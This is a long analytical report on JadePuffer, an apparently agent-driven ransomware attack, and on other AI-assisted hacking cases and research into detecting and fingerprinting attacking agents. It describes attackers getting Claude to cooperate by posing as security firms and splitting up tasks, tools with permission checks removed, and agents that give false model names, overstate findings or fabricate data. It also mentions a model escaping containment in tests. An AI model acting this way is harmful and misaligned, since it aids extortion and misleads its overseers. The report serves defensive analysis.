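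Walton and Clark agree that a person directed the agent in the sense of giving it its purpose. Walton offers no evidence that a person also guided it during the attack, and the mistakes he cites are more consistent with lax supervision than with close direction.

His point about accountability holds either way. A person who points an agent at a company's database and tells it to extort money is responsible for the result, even if the agent chooses every command.

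Silicon Canals makes a different criticism, that automating the technical work moved the bottleneck without removing it. It was partly responding to Geoff McDonald, a Microsoft researcher who warned on LinkedIn that attackers' budgets, rather than human effort, would now limit the number of extortion campaigns. *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch article, gives McDonald's figure as thousands or tens of thousands of simultaneous campaigns. TechCrunch replied that needing a person to choose each victim, provide servers and obtain a database password is still something of a bottleneck.

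That is a fair objection to McDonald's numbers, but the need for human work may not limit attacks very much. One control server can serve many attacks, a scan can produce a long list of victims, and criminals can buy passwords in bulk. Clark told CyberScoop in July that Sysdig had not seen operations against other victims, so it is unclear how much human work each additional one would take.

Silicon Canals also notes that companies selling AI-based defences gain from the claim of full autonomy, while AI developers gain from the milder version. Sysdig is in the first group, and so are most of the outside experts whom reporters quoted. Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of Salt Security, told McCann that the comments in the payloads suggest the agent "was not operating blind". In *Security Experts Discuss the Evolution of JADEPUFFER* (Alger, 2026), Diana Kelley of Noma Security called the June attack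 "highly autonomous", which is a better description than "fully autonomous". Shane Barney of Keeper Security emphasised in the same article that the operator had invested in new tools between the attacks. None of the three mentions having seen Sysdig's recording, so their comments show how specialists interpreted the report but don't corroborate it.

### What Sysdig said about the person in August

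The host of the Microsoft podcast asked whether the attackers Sysdig was tracking were people directing agents. Clark replied, "I think there's always a human behind it," and added that how the person starts the attack doesn't really matter.

How detailed the operator's instructions were may not matter to a defender, who has to stop the same payloads either way, but it matters a good deal to the question of autonomy. An operator could tell an agent to log in to a particular server with a particular password, encrypt the data and leave a ransom note, which would leave the agent only technical problems to solve. Or the operator could tell it to make money by extortion and let it choose the victim and the method. Clark's description of a person who chose the victim is closer to the first case, but nobody outside the operation has seen the instructions.

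According to the show notes, the episode explains how Clark and Morin identified "the direction of a threat actor", but neither of them explained this. They instead described how to detect an LLM from the volume of activity, the planted text and the speed of the repairs. Morin left open whether "a ransomware group or a single person" was behind the attack. She suggested that tools the attackers had built and given to the LLM might help identify them.

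"Always a human" is therefore an assumption that Clark brought to the case. It is slightly less safe now that Anthropic has found, as ITPro separately reported, that Claude escaped containment in cybersecurity tests three times and targeted other organisations. But an agent that had strayed from a test would be unlikely to return with finished ransomware, a matching key held somewhere else, and the same contact address. JadePuffer almost certainly had a person behind it, and the best evidence is this equipment, not the payloads' timing or style.

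### The unidentified model

TechCrunch also cleared up confusion that CyberScoop had caused by reporting several models alongside the list of AI providers' keys. According to Сизов, Clark confirmed in an email to TechCrunch that the keys were only loot and don't show which model was making the decisions. Sysdig could not identify that model. More than one model may have made the decisions, since a harness can give different tasks to different models, but the keys aren't evidence of that.

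In principle, the operator could have used the stolen keys later to run the agent at someone else's expense. Clark mentions that attackers can cut their costs this way, but he doesn't report that JadePuffer did so.

McDonald suspected that the agent used an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, with its safety training removed. He thought so because the leading developers' safeguards had worked well when he tested AI systems by attacking them. Sysdig neither confirmed nor ruled out his theory. It is plausible, but criminals have got past those safeguards before, including by presenting an attack as a security competition, and the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted used Anthropic's own model, Claude.

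JadePuffer's behavior doesn't settle the matter either. Clark said on the podcast that LLMs are more likely to refuse when an attacker asks them to be stealthy, so a noisy attack might come from an operator who was trying to avoid refusals from a commercial model. But a model without safeguards would also be noisy if nobody asked it to be stealthy.

Knowing which model the agent used would help investigators look for the operator's instructions. The provider of a hosted model might have a record of them, but if the model ran on the operator's own machine, only the operator would have that record.

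### Who made each decision

The evidence varies considerably by decision. In the table, "silent" means the published evidence doesn't show who or what made the decision, even where one answer is more likely.

| Decision | Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: to extort money | Ransom notes in both attacks, with the same contact address; nobody has published the agent's instructions | A human, by inference |
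| Victim: the Langflow host | No account of how the attacker found it | Silent |
| Victim: the database server | Clark says that a person chose it, but publishes no evidence of the choice | Silent, though probably a human |
| Infrastructure | A control server in June and another in July, the second with finished ransomware on it; the only trace of the staging server is a comment in the code | A human, by inference |
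| Database password | Sysdig did not see the attacker take it | Silent |
| Each technical step | Fast payloads fitted to earlier results, and responses to planted text | An agent, most clearly in the login repair |
| Approval of destruction | No sign that anyone approved it or that the agent acted without approval | Silent |
| Collection of payment | A contact address, but no published record of a reply or a payment | Silent |

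The agent therefore appears in one row, although that row covers hundreds of smaller decisions. Sysdig inferred the rows about the human from what that person had prepared, because it never observed the person.

Approval of destruction is the hardest row to fill in, partly because a person can give approval in advance. If the instructions were to encrypt the data and then delete the databases, the operator had decided on the deletion before the first payload, and the agent chose only how to carry it out. If the instructions were only to extort money, the agent may have decided on the deletion by itself. The harness might also have paused to ask the operator for approval. The same commands would have reached the database in all three cases.

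According to the July note, which Clark reproduces, victims must write in and will receive payment instructions and a key within 48 hours. The delay is a small clue that someone expected to answer the messages personally, but the author could also have copied standard wording from other ransom notes.

### A person who only watches

Suppose an operator runs the same agent twice against the same server, with the same instructions, and the model produces the same payloads both times. The operator sleeps through the first run. During the second, the operator reads every payload and could stop the agent at any point, but never does. The server receives the same data in both runs, so even a longer or more detailed recording of that data would not show which run the operator watched.

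An operator's approval can be almost as hard to detect. A harness can require approval before every action, only before dangerous ones, or never. If it required approval before every action, every gap would include the operator's response time, but a quick keystroke would fit easily into the 11 to 19 seconds between the steps of the login repair. If it required approval only before the encryption and the deletions, only the times of those steps could reveal it, and they are unpublished.

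A person who takes over is easier to detect than one who only watches. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's November 2026 report for the security company Bitdefender, describes a ransomware attack carried out partly by a human and partly by an agent, with signs of a person at the keyboard in some stages. Sysdig reports no such stage for JadePuffer. That is some evidence that nobody took over for long, but it is no evidence either way about whether somebody was watching and ready to take over.

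## Records from model providers and from attackers' own machines

The full conversation between JadePuffer's harness and its model would include the prompts, any reasoning the model wrote between payloads, and anything the operator typed. Clark had only the payloads and at least some of their results.

Investigators in that position have to weigh indirect signs. In October 2025 the security company Volexity concluded that a group apparently linked to China was using LLMs, but warned that "no single data point can provide conclusive evidence of LLM usage", as The Stack reports. In three other cases, investigators could read at least part of the conversation, which they found on the model provider's systems, on an attacker's own machine, and on a server an attacker was using to run the model.

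### The espionage campaign run through Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the hackers, and it confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers entered a target into a framework they had built, which split the work into small tasks for several copies of Claude. They got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security companies.

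Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical work" independently. It says it based this figure on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, although it holds the conversations and could have counted tasks or messages. Sysdig used similar evidence, but measured it at the target rather than at the model. Anthropic could also compare the amount of data going into Claude with the amount of text coming out. The two differed greatly, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen data rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

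It isn't clear what the 80 to 90 percent is a share of. Anthropic's shorter summary, published under the same title, applies the figure to the whole campaign. Logan Graham, who heads an Anthropic research team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, told Congress it was a share of the campaign's tasks. He said that people directed Claude and reviewed its output in the remaining tasks (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

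The figure can't be a share of working time. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In its example of a database theft, the times were two to six hours and 5 to 20 minutes. If the short times go together and the long times go together, the operator accounted for only about 3 to 5 percent of the working time.

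A bigger problem is that Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, as it acknowledges. It would have no record of work the hackers did by hand or with another company's model, so it can't know how much work there was in total. The estimate probably describes the hackers' use of Claude fairly well, but it is less informative about the campaign as a whole.

The evidence about human decisions is more useful for understanding JadePuffer. In its summary, Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign. The full report describes people approving the move from exploring a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to reach other systems, and the final choice of which data to take and keep. Claude wrote up its findings for a person to review before the attack went further.

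In the terms used for JadePuffer, this was a supervised agent. Anthropic's records contained the evidence of supervision, but a victim who recorded its own servers might have seen only hours of agent activity with a few gaps of several minutes. The victim would have had no way to tell that somebody had used those gaps to approve the next stage.

Those records also showed when people were at work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently did nothing on one Chinese holiday, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Graham told Congress that they also took lunch breaks. Anthropic used these habits as evidence that the group was Chinese, but the habits also suggest that the agents ran mainly when someone was available to supervise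 them. Sysdig could look for regular working hours in its own recording, but the clock times it has published for JadePuffer are far too few to reveal them.

Anthropic also found that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally made up data. Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. JadePuffer's unsupported claim to have backed up the victim's data may be the same kind of error. The conversation would help settle this by showing whether the agent issued any command to copy the data before making the claim.

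### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Anthropic published neither the prompts nor the logs. Its summary at first misstated the attack's peak rate as thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Speed is important to the company's argument, since its full report says that the tempo "proves" Claude was working autonomously.

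The corrected rate is still much too fast for a person to have typed each request. But Graham told Congress that the attackers had spread the work across many accounts, each with its own copy of the model. If the rate is a total for all the accounts, it doesn't show how long any one copy worked without human involvement.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are details such as internet addresses that defenders can search for in their own systems. He also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others. Sharing them privately answers part of Beaumont's complaint but doesn't let the public check Anthropic's conclusions. The Stack reports that an offensive security specialist known as djnn also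 objected that little of the information was verifiable.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, raised a more serious problem with the 80 to 90 percent figure. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene, where the model hallucinated, or which tasks AI had actually sped up compared with standard tools. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

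Klein answered some of this in his interview. He said that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He also said that Claude had to wait for a person's review after listing a target's systems and before testing them for weaknesses. He thought the campaign would have taken about ten people without Claude, but added that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Graham gave Congress the same comparison a month later and called it preliminary. Neither said how many times people had stepped in.

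Some critics doubted that Claude would have cooperated at all. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked to automate* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic had already said that the attackers got Claude to cooperate by lying about their purpose and giving it tasks that looked harmless separately. Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos thought the attackers had used an agent in place of the person who would normally operate existing tools, which is close to Anthropic's own account. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo on the case from the policy institute IAPS, similarly describes people moving from operating the attack to supervising it, and notes that the attack's actual impact is unknown.

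The critics showed that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its percentage. They gave little reason to doubt that Claude carried out a large part of the attacks, and Anthropic's admission that people approved the important steps makes its account more believable. Still, outsiders have to trust Anthropic about its conversations, much as they have to trust Sysdig about its recording.

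### Logs on an attacker's own machine

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was able to observe an attacker because the attacker's AI agent made a mistake. When the operator sent it a command through the messaging service Telegram, the agent started a file server in the operator's home directory, which exposed the operator's settings, access keys, target lists, command history and records of the agent's sessions. Unit 42 published its findings on 30 July 2026. Andy Piazza, its senior director of threat research, told IT Brew that his team could read the instructions the attacker was passing to the LLMs.

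The files identified the model as DeepSeek and the harness as Hermes Agent, an open-source program. They also showed that the operator had written a procedure that specified which script DeepSeek should use to search the internet for targets. Anyone watching from a target might have mistaken that search method for the agent's own choice.

Unit 42 recovered a session from 7 May in which the agent made many choices of its own. It began with Langflow, found 84 installations and tried to break in. When that failed, it decided Langflow wasn't worth more effort. It compared how widely people used ten families of products, looked through public attack code, and settled on n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 n8n installations it had found in China, contacted about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions, but couldn't break into those either.

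The agent wrote down some of its reasons. When it found that one n8n server required a login, it noted this and added, "Let me check other targets." Unit 42 could read this diagnosis, while Clark had to infer a similar one from JadePuffer's second attempt to create an administrator account.

Unit 42 writes that it was "unable to recover additional operator input beyond the initial task". This is good evidence that the agent worked for a long stretch by itself, but the operator may have sent other input that Unit 42 didn't recover. The operator sent at least one other command at some point, which led the agent to expose the files, and Unit 42 doesn't say whether that was in the same session.

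The settings show that the operator had removed permission checks from the AI tools so that the tools could act without asking first. This bears directly on whether a person was approving each step, and no recording from a target could have shown it.

Unit 42 claims more in its summary than its evidence supports. It says the agent's research led it to the seven vulnerabilities in the report, but it lists only the Langflow and n8n attempts as the agent's and attributes the other five entries to manual work. It also says the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes", which is hard to believe because the search contacted only about 40 addresses.

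The agent didn't fully compromise any target. The confirmed damage came from what Unit 42 calls manual campaigns, in which the attacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 marimo notebook servers. The 10 May intrusion that Sysdig attributed to an agent used the same marimo flaw, so the choice of flaw doesn't indicate whether a person or an agent is attacking.

Even "manual" is uncertain here, because Unit 42 could not establish whether Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had helped with the successful attacks. The operator had given Codex access to the folders used for developing attacks but had told it to limit the storage of its responses, and Unit 42 found no chat logs. The operator had also deleted a list of targets, so the number of victims may be higher.

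OpenAI could supply some of the missing information. It told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had already disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. The operator's storage setting didn't affect the records in OpenAI's safety systems, so clearing the logs on one machine didn't necessarily destroy the only copy.

### Instructions sent to an open model server

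Sysdig had seen an attack tool's instructions shortly before JadePuffer's ransomware attack. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how someone connected an automated hacking tool to a server running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own hardware. Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default, so anyone who could reach the server could use it. Sysdig observed the tool for about 15 hours in total on 12 and 14 June.

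The tool sent its full instructions with every request, and Sysdig could record them. The instructions divided an attack into stages, such as identifying a target's software and finding passwords in stolen files, and set a format for the model's answers so that ordinary software could process them. In one version, the model could only propose actions, and a conventional program decided whether they had worked. A recording made at the target would have shown the results, but not which decisions came from the model and which from the surrounding code.

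The instructions also changed during the first day, as the developer added new stages and rewrote old ones. Clark found that the tool used one version word for word in dozens of requests before switching to the next. He takes this as a sign that a developer was testing and improving the tool. That is likely, although the developer may have had a coding agent do the rewriting.

The instructions affect how investigators should interpret evidence from targets, because they told the model to mark the start and end of a command's output with a particular pair of made-up words. Clark treats such markers as a sign of AI-generated code, as he did the separators in the 10 May intrusion. But the tool's author specified these markers because the software needed them, and a programmer may also have required the separators in the May intrusion.

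The recording also doesn't establish which model answered, because the tool asked for at least seven by name, including commercial ones that Ollama doesn't offer. Morin later wrote that the model was a version of Llama without safety training, but according to Clark that was only one of the names requested, and the tool asked for it in its first probes. All the targets were on private practice networks. Clark acknowledges that the tool might have a legitimate purpose, although using somebody else's server without permission is illegal.

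Clark publishes no messages that a person typed during the sessions. On another open server, Zenity Labs found a conversation in which an agent was told to target a real French auction site and then told repeatedly to retry. Zenity thought a live operator might be steering the attack. The messages are only weak evidence of a person, since a harness could have produced them automatically, but an observer at the auction site could not have seen them at all.

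### What each observer could see

Clark writes of the 10 May intrusion that Sysdig "observed its actions but never its brain", and the same is true of JadePuffer. The table compares what Sysdig could observe with what investigators could observe in the other three cases.

| Case and observer | Model's input | Model's output | Human's messages | Effects on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JadePuffer, seen by Sysdig | Only results and planted text from the Langflow host | Only the payloads | None | Direct view of the Langflow host; the database server only through results that came back |
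| Claude campaign, seen by Anthropic | Yes, for Claude only | Yes, for Claude only | Those sent to Claude | Mostly through what the attackers' tools returned to Claude |
| DeepSeek campaign, seen by Unit 42 | In the recovered session | In the recovered session | The initial task | Through logs and files on the attacker's machine, some of them deleted |
| Hacking tool, seen by Sysdig at the model server | Yes, including full instructions | Available at the server, but Clark publishes only the instructions | None published, apart from instructions built into the tool | Only what the tool reported to the model, all from practice targets |

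Pasquini and colleagues call a position like Sysdig's "blind and passive", because the defender can neither read the model's messages nor question it. They use Unit 42's exposed logs as their example of the alternative.

A direct view of the target still matters, because a conversation log contains whatever the model wrote, including any false claims of success. Ideally, investigators would have both, so they could check the agent's claims against its actions.

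### The record that would settle the question

The best single record would be the harness's log of the June attack, together with the harness's settings. The opening instructions would show whether the operator supplied the root password, the database server's address and the Bitcoin address, and whether they ordered the deletions in advance. The rest of the log would show whether anyone redirected the agent later. If the payloads in the log matched those in Sysdig's recording, it would almost certainly be the right log.

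A model provider's copy would be nearly as good, but it could lack the operator's approvals. A harness can prompt the operator for permission without including that exchange in what it sends to the model. The provider would then see only a delay before the next result.

Combining the provider's copy with Sysdig's recording could solve this problem. The provider could give the time the model finished writing each payload, and Sysdig the time it arrived. The gap between the two would include any wait for approval, but not the model's writing time or the target's response time. If the gap was always a fraction of a second, nobody was approving individual steps. A complete log could show whether a person made any decisions during the attack, but not whether someone watched without intervening.

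The operator is the most obvious party to have the log. If the harness ran on one of the servers used in the attack, the hosting company might have a copy of the disk, or the police might be able to seize it. Sysdig found JadePuffer's July ransomware on the operator's server, but has not reported finding any session logs there. An agent could also expose its own records, as the one using DeepSeek did.

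If the operator used a hosted model, the provider could search its records for the ransom note's contact address and the name of the table that held the note, both of which Sysdig has published. Both strings would have appeared in the model's output if it wrote the payload that left the note. No provider appears to have announced a match.

The conversation might not be under the operator's name. Morin thinks an attack like JadePuffer may have run on stolen computing power. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider would therefore have to search its ordinary customers' accounts as well as suspicious ones. The attacker whose files Unit 42 found sent requests for Claude Code and Codex through another company's relay service, which might have kept its own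 records.

If an operator ran the model on someone else's server that was open to the internet, any record of the conversation would be with that server's owner. But Clark points out that owners of such servers usually do not monitor them and may never have recorded the requests.

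## Controlled tests of telling agents from people and scripts

Nobody outside the JadePuffer operation can check whether Sysdig's conclusion is right. In an experiment, researchers know who or what produced each session, so they can count a method's mistakes. Several studies from 2026 do this, but most compare agents with other agents. None tests the choice Sysdig faced, which was between an agent, a script and a person with a coding assistant.

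### Making an agent name its model

Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that release something valuable only after the attacker reveals information. One decoy imitates a server for MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and offers passwords and keys for electricity substations. To open a session, the agent must state which model it runs on. It must then write several short texts, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before it gets the keys.

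The researchers identify the model mainly from the name it gives. They take the first name that has the right format and isn't on their list of common false answers. If there is no such name, they compare short sequences of letters in the agent's writing with those in samples from known models and choose the closest match.

They simulated attacks using 15 models and seven kinds of task, and ran nearly all the models in three harnesses. On the two decoys that collect both names and writing, they identified the model correctly in 90 to 92 percent of runs. The result held when they left one harness or one kind of task out of the writing samples.

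Most of that accuracy came from agents answering the question. The names alone identified the right model in 88 to 90 percent of runs on these decoys, while the writing alone did so in 45 to 54 percent, even in the easiest version of the test. Guessing among 15 models would be right about 7 percent of the time, so the writing does help, but it is a poor basis for identifying the model behind a single attack.

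In about a third of the runs, agents also gave false names without being told to lie, usually the name of a retired model. In one run, a Grok model tried to open a session 123 times under 41 different names and gave its own name only once. Investigators should therefore be cautious about any model name they find in an attacker's traffic.

The researchers then told six models to claim to be a specific other model. The agents obeyed in 92 percent of runs, and the accuracy of the names they gave fell from 95 to 8 percent. The accuracy of the writing test fell only from 81 to 77 percent.

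The 77 percent result is encouraging but probably too optimistic for real attacks. The writing test had scored only 54 percent on the same decoy with all 15 models, and the six models in the lying experiment were not unusually easy to recognise in the main tests. The score may have been higher because every run had the same task and five of the six models used the same harness. The agents were also told only to hide their names, whereas an operator could ask for a different writing style or have a second model rewrite the text.

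Pasquini and colleagues suggest ignoring any declared name for which they have no writing sample. Doing so raised the combined accuracy in this experiment from 8 to 79 percent, but all three false names belonged to models outside their collection. An operator who chose a name from inside the collection would get past this defence.

### Planted instructions and harness limits

The same study compares the decoy's request for a name with a planted instruction that asks for the same information. The request got the true name in 14 of 15 runs, and the instruction got it in none of 30. Agents sent 27 messages to the address given in the instruction, but the messages were empty or contained a false name. A planted instruction can therefore reveal that an agent is present without identifying it.

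It can also reveal the decoy to the agent. The researchers examined 21 of these runs, excluding those in which the lab's network name had given the decoy away. In all 21, the agent recognised the instruction as prompt injection, and in 12 it concluded that the server was a honeypot or trap. The agents kept attacking but told their operator what they had found.

If Sysdig's planted text was an instruction and JadePuffer's agent reacted this way, the operator had a warning and still came back to the same host, perhaps because nobody read the agent's reports. The text may instead have offered only information, or the model may have been less likely to notice planted text than the models in the November study.

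To identify harnesses, Pasquini and colleagues built a decoy that imitates a system for updating a group of machines. It leaks three credentials in different formats, because some harnesses hide certain kinds of secret before the model reads them. The credential the agent uses shows what its harness let through. The decoy also delays one answer for 150 seconds to measure how long the harness waits before timing out, and records whether the agent's requests arrive together or one at a time.

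This method identified the right harness in 92 percent of runs across four harnesses. In about half of the runs, the answer depended on behaviour that the model could also have produced on its own, such as setting a time limit. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran in Claude Code, so the researchers can't fully separate that harness's behaviour from the model's.

A time limit in the agent's harness is another possible cause of the gaps in JadePuffer's timeline. Pasquini and colleagues found one harness that lets the model continue after a command has run for 60 seconds. One of JadePuffer's July gaps was 63 seconds long, but one match is weak evidence. Repeated gaps of almost the same length would be better evidence, and the full list of payload times could show whether JadePuffer had any.

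### Which agent, or whether there is one

Trace, a system by Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026), uses evidence closer to Sysdig's. It is designed to identify the model family behind an attack from the shell commands the agent runs on a honeypot. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it identified the right family in 98 percent of sessions, choosing among seven models.

This test was easy in some ways. Each family had only one model, all the agents worked on the same hacking exercise, and the test and training sessions came from the same set-up, which made differences between models easier to see. The 98 percent result therefore doesn't show that Trace is better than the writing test, or that it could identify JadePuffer's model from payloads aimed at different systems.

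Both methods assume that the attacker is an agent. *Known By Their Actions* makes the same assumption explicitly. In its scenario, a website owner has already found out by other means that a visitor is an agent, and tries to determine which of 14 models it runs on.

The assumption matters because the writing test in the November study always returns the closest known model, even if a person wrote the texts. If a person pasted the decoy's requests into a chatbot, the test might correctly identify the chatbot's model, and investigators could wrongly conclude that an agent had run the attack. A fixed script would at least have trouble producing a suitable answer to each request. Pasquini and colleagues don't report any trials with people or scripts, so their accuracy figures don't measure how often either would look like an agent.

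The researchers have also put some of the decoys on the internet and recorded real attacks. One decoy identified an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in the experiments. But outside the laboratory nobody knows what the attacker really was, so this identification, like Sysdig's, can't be checked against a known answer.

### Agents among people and bots in browsers

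*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, people and bots together, using recordings of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep bots out), 5,000 simulated bot sessions, and 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Claude used Playwright, a widely used browser automation tool, for ten tasks such as filling in forms and logging in.

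The researchers first trained four detectors to distinguish people from bots, then tested them on the Claude sessions. The detectors classed 39.1, 34.5, 30 and 0 percent of these sessions as human. After the researchers added a category for agents and retrained, three types of detector identified every agent in the test and classed no person or bot as an agent. They still identified the agents when the researchers replayed real people's mouse movements through the browser.

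The first detectors gave misleading answers because they lacked the right category. Someone investigating an intrusion could make the same mistake by considering only a script or a person at a keyboard.

The improved detectors, however, relied on missing mouse signals rather than on recognising anything like thought. Playwright can click on a page without producing the small mouse movements and scroll-wheel signals that come from a physical mouse. The researchers had expected pauses while the model was thinking, followed by bursts of action, to help identify agents. They designed four measurements to capture this rhythm, but the detector still caught every agent when they removed all four. They describe their detector as "better understood as identifying automation pipelines than as identifying agent cognition".

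An ordinary Playwright script might therefore look just like an agent. The study can't show whether it would, because the researchers generated the bot data from statistical distributions instead of recording real scripts. They also call one of the original four detectors brittle because it relies on missing mouse and scroll signals, although their own detectors rely on much the same signals.

*Whose Agent Are You?* does include real scripts, comparing six web agents with people and with three crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages automatically. A classifier that combined timing, connection details and behaviour on the page identified them with 100 percent accuracy under controlled conditions. Part of that accuracy comes from how each program connects to a website, so the result may again reflect differences in software more than in decision-making.

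*FP-Agent* (2026) compares seven browsing agents with people on three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and using a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another. Browser details were less useful when several agents shared them.

Most of these clues don't exist in the JadePuffer recording, because an attacker who sends code through a flaw in Langflow doesn't move a mouse or scroll a page. A person, a script and an agent could also use the same program to send that code, and then their connection details would match.

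### Behavioural twins

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives a more general reason why agents can be hard to tell from ordinary programs. It aims to help companies find agents that employees run on Windows computers without permission. The paper divides what an observer can learn about a program into its behaviour, β, and its identity, ι. Behaviour includes the processes the program starts, its patterns of commands and the timing of its connections. Identity consists of the names of the software and of the services it contacts.

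Two programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way. If *a* is an agent and *b* isn't, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the other program. Canale and Soulis give the example of a script that contacts an LLM service and runs commands. Its twin is the same script contacting an ordinary web service.

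The researchers tested this on one computer with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, and repeated the tests five times. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin. The stricter rule looked for a script interpreter that had an open web connection and had started a command line. The researchers' own detector, which also checks whether a program is talking to a known LLM service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of the runs.

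The experiment was small, and neither rule used timing or the content of commands. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a better behavioural detector might separate real agents from real automation, for example by measuring how soon a command follows the end of a model's response.

Sysdig couldn't use Canale and Soulis's solution. JadePuffer's harness contacted the model from the attacker's side, so that connection would not have appeared on the Langflow host. The payloads, the time between them and the reaction to planted text were all behaviour in Canale and Soulis's terms.

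In principle, then, a fixed script could have left exactly the same record. But its author would have had to include a login that failed, a suitable repair, and the right response to text that Sysdig had planted. Such a script is very unlikely. The twin argument shows that behaviour alone can't rule out a script with certainty, but an agent is still more probable than a script.

A server's owner can also change an error message or a planted password, and two programs that had sent the same payloads may then react differently. If the Langflow host was a decoy, Sysdig could have made such changes between sessions, so it matters whether the planted text stayed the same.

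Adapting to a blocked command has already become less distinctive. In July 2026 Sophos described a harmless agent that tried to download Python from its official website with certutil, a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When security software blocked the attempts, the agent switched to another tool, bitsadmin. Sophos notes that this kind of switch used to separate "an active adversary from a dumb script". It is still evidence against a simple script, but it doesn't distinguish an agent from a person, or an attack from ordinary work.

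### A proposal without a test

In June, Bollinger and colleagues proposed three kinds of evidence for separating autonomous AI from AI that a person directs:

- Timing: a person gives a command and waits for the result before giving the next, while an autonomous system can work continuously.
- Decisions: an autonomous system may take routes that a person would not, and keep correcting itself when it meets an obstacle.
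- Output: an autonomous system may do far more than its task requires.

They discussed these with three experts, all of whom distrusted timing. Two thought it was too easy to fake, and the third said that an agent with no deadline might work at an ordinary pace without trying to deceive anyone.

The experts thought output was the most reliable of the three. People have limited time and energy, so they usually do only what they need to. An AI system might disguise a whole program where a person would disguise only one function, or use great skill against an unimportant target.

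This is hard to apply to JadePuffer. Nobody outside the operation knows what the operator asked for, so outsiders can't judge whether more than 600 payloads was excessive. The proposal also deals mainly with AI that has escaped its operators' control. By Clark's account, JadePuffer's agent chose its own steps to pursue a person's aim, so it fits neither category neatly. The experts doubted that the two categories were separate.

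Bollinger and colleagues write that their proposal rests on "expert judgement and theoretical reasoning, not empirical testing", and recommend trying it on agents in controlled exercises. No such test appears to have followed. Morin's use of pauses to detect a person resembles their timing evidence and also appears to be untested. Real incidents provide little help, because security teams generally don't record whether an attacker used AI. One expert explained that teams don't need to know this to stop a break-in.

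A useful test would send four kinds of attacker against copies of the same server: fixed scripts, people with coding assistants, supervised agents and autonomous agents. The organisers would give investigators the recordings without saying which was which. The results would show how often investigators using Sysdig's methods mistake a person for an agent, and whether they can tell supervised agents from autonomous ones.

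### False alarms among millions of visitors

Even a very accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose 8 of 8 million interactions with a honeypot come from agents. Palisade's honeypot detected possible agents at about this rate, though nobody knows how many it missed. If a test catches all eight agents and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other interactions, about 80 of the 88 interactions it flags will be false alarms.

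The test produces about 80 false alarms, so the share of flags that are right is 8 ÷ (8 + 80), or about 9 percent. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Other interactions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 800 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 80 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 8 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 0.8 | 91% |

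The experiments are far too small to establish rates this low. Choudhary and colleagues repeated their main test ten times with about 154 human sessions in each test set, so they tested at most about 1,500 different human sessions. Finding no false alarms among 1,500 sessions can't rule out a true rate of one in 500, which would mean 16,000 false alarms among 8 million visitors. Researchers would need roughly 300,000 sessions without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 100,000.

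A test can be useful even if only 9 percent of the interactions it flags come from agents, because it reduces 8 million interactions to 88 that someone can examine. If a second test kept all eight agents and only one in 20 of the false alarms, 12 interactions would remain, eight of them from agents. This improvement depends on the tests making different mistakes. Both might wrongly flag a person who pastes everything into a chatbot.

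### Judging a single case

Sysdig's analysts had hundreds of payloads to compare and could ask whether one explanation fitted all of them, so their conclusion about JadePuffer doesn't depend on a single yes-or-no test.

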